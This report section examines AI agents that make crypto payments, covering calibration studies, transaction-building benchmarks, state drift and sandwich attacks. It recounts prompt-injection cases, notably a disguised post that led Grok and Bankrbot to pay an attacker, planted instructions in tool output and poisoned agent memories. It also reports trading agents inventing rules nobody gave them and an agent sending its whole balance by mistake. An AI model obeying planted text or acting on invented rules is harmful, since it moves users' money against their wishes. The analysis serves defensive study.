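### Can the model's stated confidence supply the probability?

The easiest way to get q is to ask the model for it. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

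Several studies compare stated confidence with results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 difficult software tasks, then a second agent running on the same model inspected each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then to try to resolve them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) includes a quiz on reading charts, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests whether models can identify who wrote a text.

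| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Actually right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Software changes | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Software changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | Khaitan and colleagues |
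| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | Sánchez |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | Sánchez |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | Sánchez |
| Identifying authors | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| Identifying authors | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| Identifying authors | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | *Frontier models need only one text* |

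Most of the models are overconfident, though the two Fable models are underconfident. On the charts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same stated confidence, but Gemini was wrong more than five times as often. A stated confidence of 98% therefore means little without a record of that model's accuracy on that kind of task.

Paying an invoice is much easier than settling a conjecture, so the largest gaps probably exaggerate the problem. Results on more routine work are mixed. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities on medical questions exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which had models extract facts from police reports of car crashes, found a calibration error of 2.82 points for Claude Fable 5.1 but only 0.27 for another frontier model. An error of 0.27 points is excellent by ordinary standards,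 but it is still nearly three times the 0.1 points between Maria's threshold and certainty.

The author-identification results show how much rare confident mistakes would cost at her stakes. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80% in only 0.3% of its answers, and it stated confidence of 25% or more in only a quarter of its answers. If it acted only when its confidence was at least 80%, gaining $1 when right and losing $1,000 when wrong, then over 1,000 texts it would be right fewer than 250 times and gain less than $250, but it would be wrong three times and lose $3,000.

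Stated confidence is more useful for ranking. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator could use such a ranking to decide which payments a person should review first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that the numbers need recalibration against past results before anyone treats them as probabilities.

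Recalibration can make a model's estimates right on average but leave them with little other useful information. Kaddour and colleagues used a standard statistical correction to cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 42 points to one. But the model's ranking was barely better than guessing (58%), and the correction couldn't improve it. The corrected estimates were mostly close to the 35% average, so an agent relying on them would never pay.

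Long tasks make overconfidence worse. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 300 questions by searching for information, and asked it at each step how likely it was to succeed. It overestimated its chances by 24.5 points at early steps and 60.8 points at late ones, although the late figure rests on only 13 observations. A payment agent also tends to search and read before it pays, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that tools that return noisy evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident.

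*Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that an agent's confidence partway through a task predicts the outcome better in coding, where each command changes the system, than in research. Blockchain transactions also change the system, but most of what an agent does before its first payment is closer to research.

Training may help, up to a point. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for confidence that matched the outcome. The models got better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. A payment agent trained this way might learn that invoices without a currency are risky, but still not notice when it has misread one.

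Even if a model were perfectly calibrated at 99.9%, that would be hard to verify. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of making about 3,000 payments without a mistake, so showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 representative test payments with no errors. The chart quiz had only 102 questions per model. Only one of the conjectures received a probability of 90% or more, and the model failed to resolve it.

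### Can agreement among repeated samples supply it?

An operator can also run the agent several times and compare the calls, which works well for detecting high uncertainty. With the ambiguous invoice, ten independent samples would all agree only about 0.3% of the time (0.55¹⁰ + 0.45¹⁰). If two samples contain different amounts, at least one is wrong, and the agent has good reason to stop.

Unanimity is much weaker evidence. Ten samples would still all match about one time in 20 if the model had only a 74% probability of producing that call. More samples would give a better estimate of how likely the model is to produce that call, but the call may still be wrong. If 0.5% of invoices contain something that misleads every sample, the error rate cannot fall below 0.5% however many samples the operator takes, and that is five times the rate Maria can accept.

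Different models can also make the same mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict before each software task whether it would succeed, all three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Asking reviewers to look for bugs instead lowered agreement to 44% of cases and raised the share of correct agreements to 38%. These predictions were about hard tasks, so the figures don't apply to payments, but they show that unanimous answers can be wrong more often than right.

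Lowering the accuracy threshold may be easier than reaching it. If Maria's wallet limits the loss from any wrong call to $30, an agent that gains $1 from a correct payment needs to be right 96.8% of the time. Showing that would take about 92 flawless test payments instead of 3,000.

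## Mistakes agents make when they build a transaction

To turn a request into a call, an agent picks a contract, a function, a recipient and an amount, converts the amount to base units, and puts the steps in order if there is more than one. A mistake at any of these points can produce a valid call that the user didn't intend.

### From a request to a call

Suppose Maria asks her agent to swap 1,000 USDC for WETH and send the WETH to Ben. The agent can do this in three calls: approve the exchange, swap, and transfer the WETH. *INTENT2TX* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of language models writing calls like these, and the examples show how most of the choices involved can go wrong.

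Maria refers to tokens and exchanges by name, but a call needs an address. Names aren't unique, because anyone can create a token called USDC. A model that doesn't know the right address may also invent one. When Ministral 14B had to settle a dispute on a specialised contract, it gave the contract's address as all zeros. Ethereum doesn't revert a call to an address with no code. The transaction transfers any ether attached to it and does nothing else, but the receipt still records a success.

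Choosing the right function can be hard because many contracts have several with similar names. On Uniswap, a popular exchange, `swapExactETHForTokens` sells ether and `swapExactTokensForETH` buys it. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to sell a token for ether, it chose `swapExactETHForTokens`.

The recipient's address is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits, and the model has to reproduce all of them. Changing one digit gives another address that can also receive tokens. An agent can also confuse the recipient with the contract it is calling, which is one way tokens get stuck.

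Users often leave the agent to work out the amount. The agent has to look up a balance for "half my WETH" and a price for "$300 worth", so a stale or misread lookup results in the wrong payment. A request can also contain several numbers with different roles, such as the amount the user pays and the minimum output. In one of Pan and colleagues' requests, the user wants to swap 0.0534 ETH for at least 153.71 million units of a token.

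Agents make other errors when converting to base units, besides the confusion over decimals and cents. Llama put 0.015874411512787778 into a field that accepts only whole numbers, which is harmless because the call cannot be encoded. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped the 0.49 when sending 15,107,747.49 SPELL. That amount is negligible, but the same mistake on a payment of 1.49 WETH would leave out about a third of it.

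Agents sometimes have to supply arguments that the request doesn't include. For a swap dated 28 November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a deadline in mid-March, so the exchange would reject the swap as expired. An invented recipient or minimum output could cost the user far more.

Finally, the agent must put the steps in the right order. If it swaps before it approves, the swap reverts. If it approves and the swap then fails, the allowance remains. Later steps may also depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose the exchange quotes 0.262 WETH but Maria receives 0.242, and the agent tries to send Ben the quoted amount. The transfer reverts unless she already had at least 0.02 WETH, in which case the missing 0.02 comes out of her savings.

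### How often the finished call has the right effect

Pan and colleagues built their benchmark, Intent2Tx, from 300 days of Ethereum transactions between March 2025 and January 2026. They kept successful calls to contracts with published source code and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer what a user might have asked for to produce each one. This gave 29,921 requests that take one transaction and 1,575 that take several. Sixteen models then attempted a sample of the requests, using a list of common addresses.

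For the single-step requests, Pan and colleagues ran each model's call on a copy of Ethereum as it stood one block before the original transaction. They report executability, the share of calls that run without reverting. They also report state consistency, the share whose effects on accounts, such as changes in token balances, are within 1% of the original's. The difference between the two is the share of calls that ran but had effects outside that margin.

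| Model | Executed, no examples | Reference effect, no examples | Executed, with examples | Reference effect, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 61.8% | 54.1% | 74.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 60.5% | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 47.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 20.8% | 50.5% | 49.2% |

Without examples, 7.7% of all GPT 5.2's calls ran but had a different effect, which was about one in eight of the calls that ran. Adding three similar past cases and their correct calls to the context reduced this to 4.7% of all calls, or about one in sixteen of those that ran.

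Llama 3.1 8B is by far the worst model in the table, but only 1.3% of its calls ran with a different effect from the one requested, because most of its mistakes made the call fail. Without examples, about one in six of GPT 5.2's mistakes ran, compared with one in sixty of Llama's. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but each one is more likely to move money.

A different effect isn't always the agent's mistake. Gemini inferred the requests from the transactions, so a request may leave out something the original user decided, such as which exchange to use. Some of the requests also seem to be wrong. The request for at least 153.71 million tokens came from a swap with a minimum of about 1.537 billion, assuming the usual 18 decimals. Another gives a deadline of 5 May 2025, but the time in the original call is 3 May.

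However, state consistency misses some real mistakes. No other traders are active on the copied blockchain, so a swap with a minimum output of zero returns the same amount as one with a sensible minimum, and both count as correct. Every request also comes from a transaction that succeeded, so none of them tests whether a model refuses or questions a request when it should.

The gain from examples may also be overstated, because the system chose them mainly by matching the correct contract and function, which an agent with a new request doesn't yet know.

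Comparing the text of the calls would have been much less informative, because different calls can do the same thing, for example with a different deadline. When GPT 5.2 was given no examples, only 6% of its calls passed a strict comparison with the original call, although 54.1% had the same effect.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models have since replaced the best ones tested in Intent2Tx, and models have improved quickly on common requests. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary swaps on Ethereum exchanges. Claude 4 built 87% of them correctly in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 built 96% in March 2026. Better instructions and automatic checks around the model raised this to 99.9%. Ordinary swaps are among the easiest transactions to build because models have seen so many,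 whereas Intent2Tx also includes lending, voting and obscure contracts. Pan and colleagues found that training a small model on common kinds of transaction improved it only unevenly on rarer ones.

A model can do better on long tasks than on short ones. *EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 62 tasks that take one action and 45 that take two to six, such as approving a token, adding it to an exchange's pool and depositing the receipt to earn rewards. The models wrote code for each transaction, and the benchmark ran it on a copy of BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest total score, passed an average of 41 of the 45 longer tasks (91%) and 35 of the 62 short ones (56%) over five rounds.

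Feedback probably explains much of this. In the longer tasks, the model could plan, check balances and allowances, and see each transaction's result before writing the next. In the short tasks, it had one attempt. But some models did badly even with feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 25 of the short tasks and only 13 of the long ones.

Feedback also helps less with real money, because an agent that sends the wrong amount finds out only after the loss.

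The requests in EVM-QuestBench are clear, so ambiguity doesn't explain many of the failures. Three models rated the wording and classed 90% of the templates as precise and none as vague. Pan and colleagues object that such requests read like lists of steps, which real users wouldn't write. The scoring is generous, since a transaction that runs and calls the right contract and function but moves the wrong amount can still earn 70 out of 100 points. The pass counts above are stricter because they require every check to succeed.

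Scores varied between rounds too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 8,017 and 8,403 points out of 10,700, but Qwen3-235B ranged from 4,735 to 6,300. The amounts and wording also changed between rounds, so the models' random sampling does not account for all of this variation.

### Trades that follow the request and still lose money

A call can match the request in every respect and still be a terrible trade. Suppose Maria asks to swap 100,000 USDC in a pool with 380,000 USDC and 100 WETH. At the current price of 3,800 USDC, she might expect about 26.3 WETH, but her own order moves the price. The pool keeps the product of its two balances at 38,000,000, so once it holds 480,000 USDC it must keep 38,000,000 / 480,000 ≈ 79.2 WETH. She gets only 20.8 WETH, losing about a fifth of her money without any attack.

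A minimum output doesn't help if the agent sets it the usual way, by asking the exchange for a quote and subtracting a small tolerance. The quote is already 20.8 WETH, so a minimum 1% lower lets the trade through. This minimum protects Maria only against changes after the quote.

*DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice this. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini to turn requests into trading plans, then ran the swaps against a simulated pool. They counted a trade as unsafe if it moved the price by more than 5%. With ordinary prompts, each set of 75 plans produced between 14 and 19 unsafe trades. The number depends on the pool sizes the researchers chose, and both models are small and cheap.

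Telling the models to make the plan safe eliminated the unsafe trades on these requests, though some plans avoided them only because they couldn't run. Even then, at most a third of the plans contained all the required steps, settings and protections, and for GPT-5.4 mini the share was 7%.

Kumar and colleagues also changed requests in ways that should have a predictable effect. For instance, a trade 100 times larger shouldn't have weaker protection, and if the user leaves out an essential detail, the model shouldn't invent it. Without safety instructions, Gemini broke the expected pattern in 15 of 32 pairs of requests and GPT in 16 of 33. With safety instructions, the figures fell to 4 of 30 for Gemini and 2 of 28 for GPT.

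### What the request leaves out

Missing details also cause trouble when agents write contracts rather than call them. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) had models write contracts from short descriptions of existing ones, then ran the same test transactions on each new contract and its original. Across 500 contracts, a model that wrote the code straight away matched the original on 53.9% of transactions. A system that asked questions first reached 72.9%, and almost all of the improvement came from the answers. Checking and repairing the code afterwards added at most about one point, and automatic security rewriting made the contracts considerably less faithful to the originals.

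In one case, the description of a contract didn't specify who could use its functions. The model followed convention and added restrictions, such as letting only an owner pause the contract, and the result matched 25% of transactions. A single answer clarifying that anyone could use every function raised this to 100%.

The answers came from another model that could read the original contract, so the gain is probably larger than it would be with human clients, who may be unsure what they want. Even the better system's contracts passed every test only about 20% of the time. Goel and colleagues suspect that agents acting on ordinary requests have the same problem, but they haven't tested this.

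A payment agent could likewise ask Maria whether "2500" means dollars or cents before it builds the call. Reviewing the finished call helps less if the reviewer has only the same ambiguous invoice.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Agents can also misread instructions that are complete. In the deployment that Barton and colleagues describe, 3,505 agents traded real ether for three weeks, each in its user's account. Users set their preferences with sliders and written strategies, and the agents chose the trades. Before the launch, the developers examined the reasons test agents gave for their decisions and found that 57% of decisions to sell cited a rule that nobody had given the agent, such as "Rule A". The share fell to 3% after the developers removed legal-sounding wording from the prompt, told the model that its past decisions weren't precedents, and told it not to invent rules.

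The agents also treated rough guidance as exact. When instructed to "allocate up to 33%", they made a third their target, and some traded repeatedly to get back to it. The order of information in the prompt also affected their decisions. After the developers moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the agents mentioned the fee in 74% of decisions, up from 3%. Some agents then avoided trading because of fees.

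In a separate test, the developers swapped the tokens' names but kept the market data the same. Models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations mentioned only the data. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the agent chose a trade for a sensible reason.

An agent can make any of these errors and still produce a well-formed call. During the three weeks, 99.9% of the trades that passed the system's checks settled successfully, but this figure doesn't measure how many of them the users would have wanted.

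### Lobstar Wilde

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens when it meant to give about $300 worth. Its developer, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000, an account on the social network X and tools for trading on Solana, a blockchain whose currency is SOL. Someone else had created the LOBSTAR token in the agent's honour and sent the agent 5% of the supply.

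In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains what happened. The agent had made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and giving it to people who begged for money online. Then its session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash didn't trigger this step. Pash had to start a new session.

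The agent still had its notes on disk, including a description of its personality, but it no longer knew that it already owned millions of tokens, because that information had existed only in the lost conversation. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading old conversations. From these it relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not what was in its wallet.

A user on X then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance, which was about 52 million tokens. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of them.

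The agent should have transferred the balance after the purchase minus the balance before, but it looked only at the balance after. The rest of the call was correct, so the transfer went through.

Reported values of the tokens differ. Pash puts the value at roughly $450,000 and SolanaFloor, a news site, at $441,000, while Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives about $250,000. These paper values multiply the number of tokens by a price that was changing quickly. The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 from selling because there were too few buyers. In a simple exchange pool, a seller can never take out more of the other currency than the pool holds, however high the last price was.

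Outsiders suggested a different cause. According to ChainCatcher, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,283, about a thousand times as many. Branch, a user on X, suggested that the agent had misread the token's decimals or that an interface had formatted the number wrongly.

Pash's explanation fits better. A decimals error would multiply the intended amount by a thousand, and the result would equal the wallet's whole balance only by coincidence. The digits of 52,439 and 52,439,283 would match after a decimals error, but also if someone had calculated the "intended" number by dividing the real one by a thousand. The valuations don't settle the matter, because if 52,439 tokens were worth $320, the whole transfer was worth about $320,000, which lies between the reported figures.

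Some people suspected that the mistake was staged for publicity. The price of LOBSTAR rose by more than 30% as the story spread, and the agent's wallet collected a fee on every trade. By Pash's account, the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, argues that it doesn't matter whether the mistake was genuine, because agents with live wallets and no transaction limits could fail in this way regardless. This is reasonable as a warning to developers, but it does matter if the case is used as evidence of how agents behave in unstaged conditions. The main evidence about this agent's reasoning comes from the person who ran it.

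### Planted instructions and false memories

Lobstar Wilde's gift could have happened without an attacker, and Pash found no sign of one. Other agents have paid the wrong person because an attacker wrote text for them to read.

Because a model reads everything in one context, it can mistake a sentence in a web page or an invoice for an instruction. An attacker may plant text that gives a false recipient or a false purpose for a payment. In the *Proof-Gated Signing* trials, one piece of planted text appeared in the output of a price-quoting tool and directed the agent to a fee collector. A false purpose can be harder to spot because the extra payment looks like the fees and deposits that real transactions involve.

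The problem can last because many agents save notes and read them in later sessions. If false information gets into the notes, the agent may later treat it as something it learned for itself. Suppose an agent reads a page that gives a false address for Ben and saves it as a contact. A month later, Maria asks the agent to pay Ben. Her request is genuine and the agent reads nothing suspicious that day, but the money goes to the wrong person. Anyone who inspects only that session won't find the cause, because the agent used its own contact list correctly.

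An agent can also form false memories without an attacker. Barton and colleagues point out that a trading agent can invent a rule, record decisions based on it, and later treat those decisions as evidence for the rule, paying fees each time it trades. They also found that retrieving old text by similarity often made the problem worse, because the market and the user's settings had changed since the agent wrote it.

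On 4 May 2026, an attacker used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to trigger a crypto payment from Grok's own wallet. Grok answers questions publicly on X, where an agent called Bankrbot makes crypto payments in response to posts. Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a disguised payment instruction, Grok's public reply put it into plain English, and Bankrbot carried it out. The attacker received 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

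The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) attributes the loss to the way the AI interpreted its input, not to a flaw in a contract. The contract was not at fault, and nobody stole a private key, but the design of the payment system seems at least as important as either model's interpretation. Grok decoded the message correctly, and the order that Bankrbot followed did come from the account that controlled the wallet, but the system should not have treated a chatbot's public reply as permission to spend.

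Bankr's developers had known about this danger and made an earlier version of the agent ignore replies from Grok, but they left the block out when they rewrote the software. The developer said 80% of the funds came back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* records that the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon after the transfer, and that linked funds were later returned or converted.

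Mao and colleagues call attacks like this cross-layer, meaning that a failure in one part of a system, such as the model's reasoning, causes harm in another part without breaking that part's own defences.

The attack on AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, was a different kind of failure, though it looks similar. On 18 March 2025, someone got into its control dashboard and queued two instructions to send money. The agent sent 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) and the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) both mention malicious prompts, but the agent's maintainer said that the attacker hadn't manipulated the AI.

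The maintainer's distinction is useful. The agent took its real instructions from the dashboard, so even a model that could perfectly separate its owner's orders from strangers' text would have sent the money. Better passwords or access controls might have prevented the theft, but a more sceptical model probably wouldn't have. With a stolen private key, the model matters even less, because the thief can sign transactions without the agent.

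## What can change between the decision and its execution

An agent can build the right call and still get a bad result, because it chooses the call based on one state of the blockchain and the contract runs on a later one. State drift is any change in blockchain state between the time someone checks a transaction and the time it executes. In the notation used earlier, the agent expects Y(S₀, T), where S₀ is the state it read, but the nodes compute Y(S₁, T), where S₁ is the state just before the transaction executes.

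Programmers have long called this kind of error "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks that it may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the same problem between one action of a language-model agent and the next. In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten agents that operate web browsers and found the problem widespread. For example, an advertisement may load over a button while the model is deciding to click it, so the click lands on the advertisement.

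### Slow models, waiting transactions and moving prices

The state an agent reads may already be out of date. Contracts get market prices from oracles, services that copy prices onto the blockchain. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) compares 164,002 prices from one oracle, Pyth, with the prices on the exchange OKX at the same moment. The Pyth prices had a median age of 2 seconds, but 21.4% were at least 5 seconds old, and older prices tended to be further from OKX's.

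The model then takes time to decide. Jiang and colleagues write that browser agents take seconds, and sometimes longer, because the model may reason over a long context or use other tools before it acts. If an agent takes a minute to decide, Ethereum adds about five blocks. Stopping an agent's trading can also be slow. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

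A signed transaction waits for a place in a block, and it may wait much longer if its fee is too low. Even if it gets into the next block, other transactions may run before it. It therefore often runs against a state that didn't exist when the agent signed it.

Changes between the decision and its execution affect some calls more than others. Maria's payment to Ben either moves 25 USDC or reverts, whatever other people do in the same block. A swap's result depends on the trades that execute in the pool before it. Those trades sometimes help the agent. If someone sells ETH to the pool first, the agent's USDC buys more ETH.

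### One swap, worked through

Suppose a pool that charges no fee holds 1,000 ETH and 2,500,000 USDC, and the product of the two reserves stays at 2.5 billion. An agent decides to swap 100,000 USDC for ETH and sets a minimum output of zero. If no other trade changes the reserves first, the pool ends up with 2,600,000 USDC and keeps 2,500,000,000 / 2,600,000 ≈ 961.54 ETH. The agent receives the other 38.46 ETH.

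Now suppose another trader sees the pending swap and places one trade before it and one after it.

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,500,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Other trader pays 500,000 USDC | 3,000,000 | 833.33 | 166.67 ETH |
| Agent pays 100,000 USDC | 3,100,000 | 806.45 | 26.88 ETH |
| Other trader sells 166.67 ETH | 2,569,061 | 973.12 | 530,939 USDC |

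The other trader makes about 30,900 USDC. The agent gets 11.58 ETH (30%) less than it expected. All three trades are valid, and the contract prices each of them correctly.

An attacker with more capital could take more. If the attacker put 5,000,000 USDC into the first trade, the agent would receive only 4.39 ETH and the attacker would make about 89,000 USDC. In a pool without fees, a minimum output of zero lets an attacker with enough capital take almost all of the 100,000 USDC.

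In a sandwich attack on Ethereum, a bot typically finds the victim's swap in the mempool, places one trade before it and one after, and bids in an auction to get all three into a block in that order. This is one of a wider group of strategies that profit from controlling which transactions go into a block and in what order. The profit available this way is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Algithami therefore advises that agents treat the public mempool as hostile rather than as a neutral queue.

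The agent could have protected itself by setting a minimum output of 38.08 ETH, 1% below the quote. After the attacker spent 500,000 USDC on ETH, the pool would have offered the agent only 26.88 ETH, so the swap would have reverted. The agent would have kept its 100,000 USDC and lost only the gas. The attacker could have sold the 166.67 ETH back for exactly the 500,000 USDC spent, making no profit. In a real pool, the attacker would also have paid the trading fee twice.

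But the attacker can read the minimum in the pending transaction and make a smaller trade. A first purchase of about 12,840 USDC would reduce the agent's output to exactly that minimum, 38.08 ETH. The swap would still go through, and the attacker would make about 1,040 USDC. The tolerance therefore limits the agent's loss from drift, in this case to 0.38 ETH.

A tolerance of zero would remove even that loss, but the smallest purchase by anyone else would then make the swap revert. *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025), a study of the Solana blockchain, describes some transactions that failed because they demanded an exact exchange rate and others that failed because the price moved more than the trader allowed.

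The minimum works equally well against price changes that nobody intended, because the check doesn't depend on why the price moved. If the 500,000 USDC had come from an ordinary buyer who kept the ETH, the agent would still have received 26.88 ETH without a minimum.

Even experts sometimes leave the minimum at zero, as Vitalik Buterin did in May 2026 when he sold 26,544 tokens he had received in a giveaway. According to Protos' *JaredFromSubway.eth sandwich attacked Vitalik Buterin*, a bot sold the same token immediately before him and bought it back immediately after. Buterin received 0.00197 ETH, worth just under $5, and the bot made no profit after gas fees. With so little at stake, a careful minimum may not have been worth his time. The danger is that an agent may use the same setting for a $100,000 trade.

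### Replaced code, raised fees and vanishing counterparties

A smart contract runs its code exactly as written, but someone may be able to replace that code after an agent decides to call it. An upgradeable contract keeps a fixed address and forwards each call to code at a second address, and an administrator can change which address it forwards to. Suppose an agent examines a pool's code, finds it sound and signs a swap. If the administrator points the pool to different code before the swap executes, the same signed call runs the new code, which might take the tokens and return nothing.

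*The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, and found that administrators had upgraded about 10% of them. Many contracts share the same underlying code, so replacing it once can affect thousands of them. Upgrades also fix bugs, and an agent that avoided all upgradeable contracts couldn't use USDC, whose code Circle can replace.

Tokens that deduct a percentage fee from every transfer create a similar risk when their owner can change the fee. Suppose Maria's agent sends Ben 1,000 such tokens when the fee is 1%, expecting him to receive 990. If the owner raises the fee to 90% before the transfer executes, he receives 100. Maria loses exactly 1,000 tokens in both cases, so she can't detect the higher fee from her own balance. `transfer` has no equivalent of the minimum output, so the agent can't specify in that call how much Ben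 must receive.

*Proof-Gated Signing* includes both attacks in its test suite, along with sandwich attacks. In the payment version, the token's owner sets the fee to zero while the agent's transaction is being checked, then raises it to between 30% and 90%. The scenarios are scripted, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how common they are.

The other party to a trade can also change its own account. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, matches orders on its own servers and settles them afterwards on the Polygon blockchain. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin et al., 2026) describes traders who exploit the delay. In the last few seconds of a five-minute window, a trader bets that Bitcoin will rise, and Polymarket reports a match. If Bitcoin falls, the trader empties the wallet or revokes the exchange's allowance before the trade settles, and the settlement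 reverts. The trader keeps the stake, and the other party gets no payout for a winning bet.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, about 0.3% of settlements (2,037,304) reverted. Shen and colleagues attribute 48.8% of these to deliberate cancellation, which saved the cancelling traders a net $103.7 million. The hourly failure rate peaked at 24.3% on 4 May 2026. Polymarket changed its wallets that day, and the rate has since averaged 0.04%.

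A revert can therefore be harmful. An agent that treats the reported match as a completed trade may make a second trade to offset it. If the settlement reverts, the agent is left with only the second trade. It can avoid this by waiting until the settlement has succeeded, but this delays its next trade.

### Why better reasoning doesn't close the gap

When the agent signs, S₁, the state in which its transaction will execute, doesn't exist yet. It depends on what other people do next, and some of them will be responding to the agent's own transaction. A stronger model could estimate the risks better, as an experienced trader would, but it couldn't observe S₁ in advance. Longer reasoning can increase the risk, because the state has more time to change before the agent signs.

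A correct decision can therefore still execute badly. Swapping 100,000 USDC for about 38 ETH was reasonable given the reserves the agent saw. The same call became a bad trade when those reserves changed, although the agent had made no mistake about the token, amount or price.

Jiang and colleagues trace the problem in browsers to the lack of an atomic step, one that checks the page and acts on it with no chance for anything to change in between. They instead check the page for changes immediately before each click, which shortens the interval in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to around a tenth of a second but doesn't eliminate it. An agent on a blockchain can likewise reread the reserves or simulate the transaction just before signing, but the blockchain's state can still change while the transaction waits for a block.

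On a blockchain, unlike on a web page, a contract can test a condition and move money in one atomic transaction, so no other transaction can run in between. A swap's minimum output already checks the amount received this way, and a wallet can use post-conditions to check its other balances and permissions too.

The instruction "Swap 100,000 USDC for ETH" was right for S₀ but wrong for S₁, while "Swap 100,000 USDC for at least 38.08 ETH, or do nothing" is sensible for both. Better reasoning still helps the agent choose the condition, because an agent that misreads the quote could set the minimum far too low.

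### How often transactions drift

*Proof-Gated Signing* didn't measure how often real transactions execute differently from their simulations. Its author, Bravish Ghosh, calls that measurement the most valuable next step.

The closest measurement is in *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026). Heimbach and Babel reran transactions from September 2025 on older states and compared the values that each run wrote to the contracts' storage. On Ethereum, an average of 78.5% of the values matched with the state at the start of the same block, and 59.6% matched with the state from 20 blocks (about four minutes) earlier. On Base, a faster blockchain built on top of Ethereum, the figures were 67.8% and 43.1%, even though 20 blocks there take only 40 seconds. Exchanges, lending and similar services were more sensitive than average. On Ethereum, their figure fell from 68.1% to 51.8% when the state was five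 blocks older.

Drift is common in these results, but most of it is probably harmless. If someone else pays Ben just before Maria does, her payment writes a different final balance for him and counts as a mismatch, but he still gets her 25 USDC. Heimbach and Babel consider it more serious when a transaction writes to different storage locations, because this suggests that the code took a different path. On Ethereum, the average overlap in storage locations fell from 94.6% to 75.6% over the same 20 blocks, although the median transaction wrote to exactly the same locations throughout.

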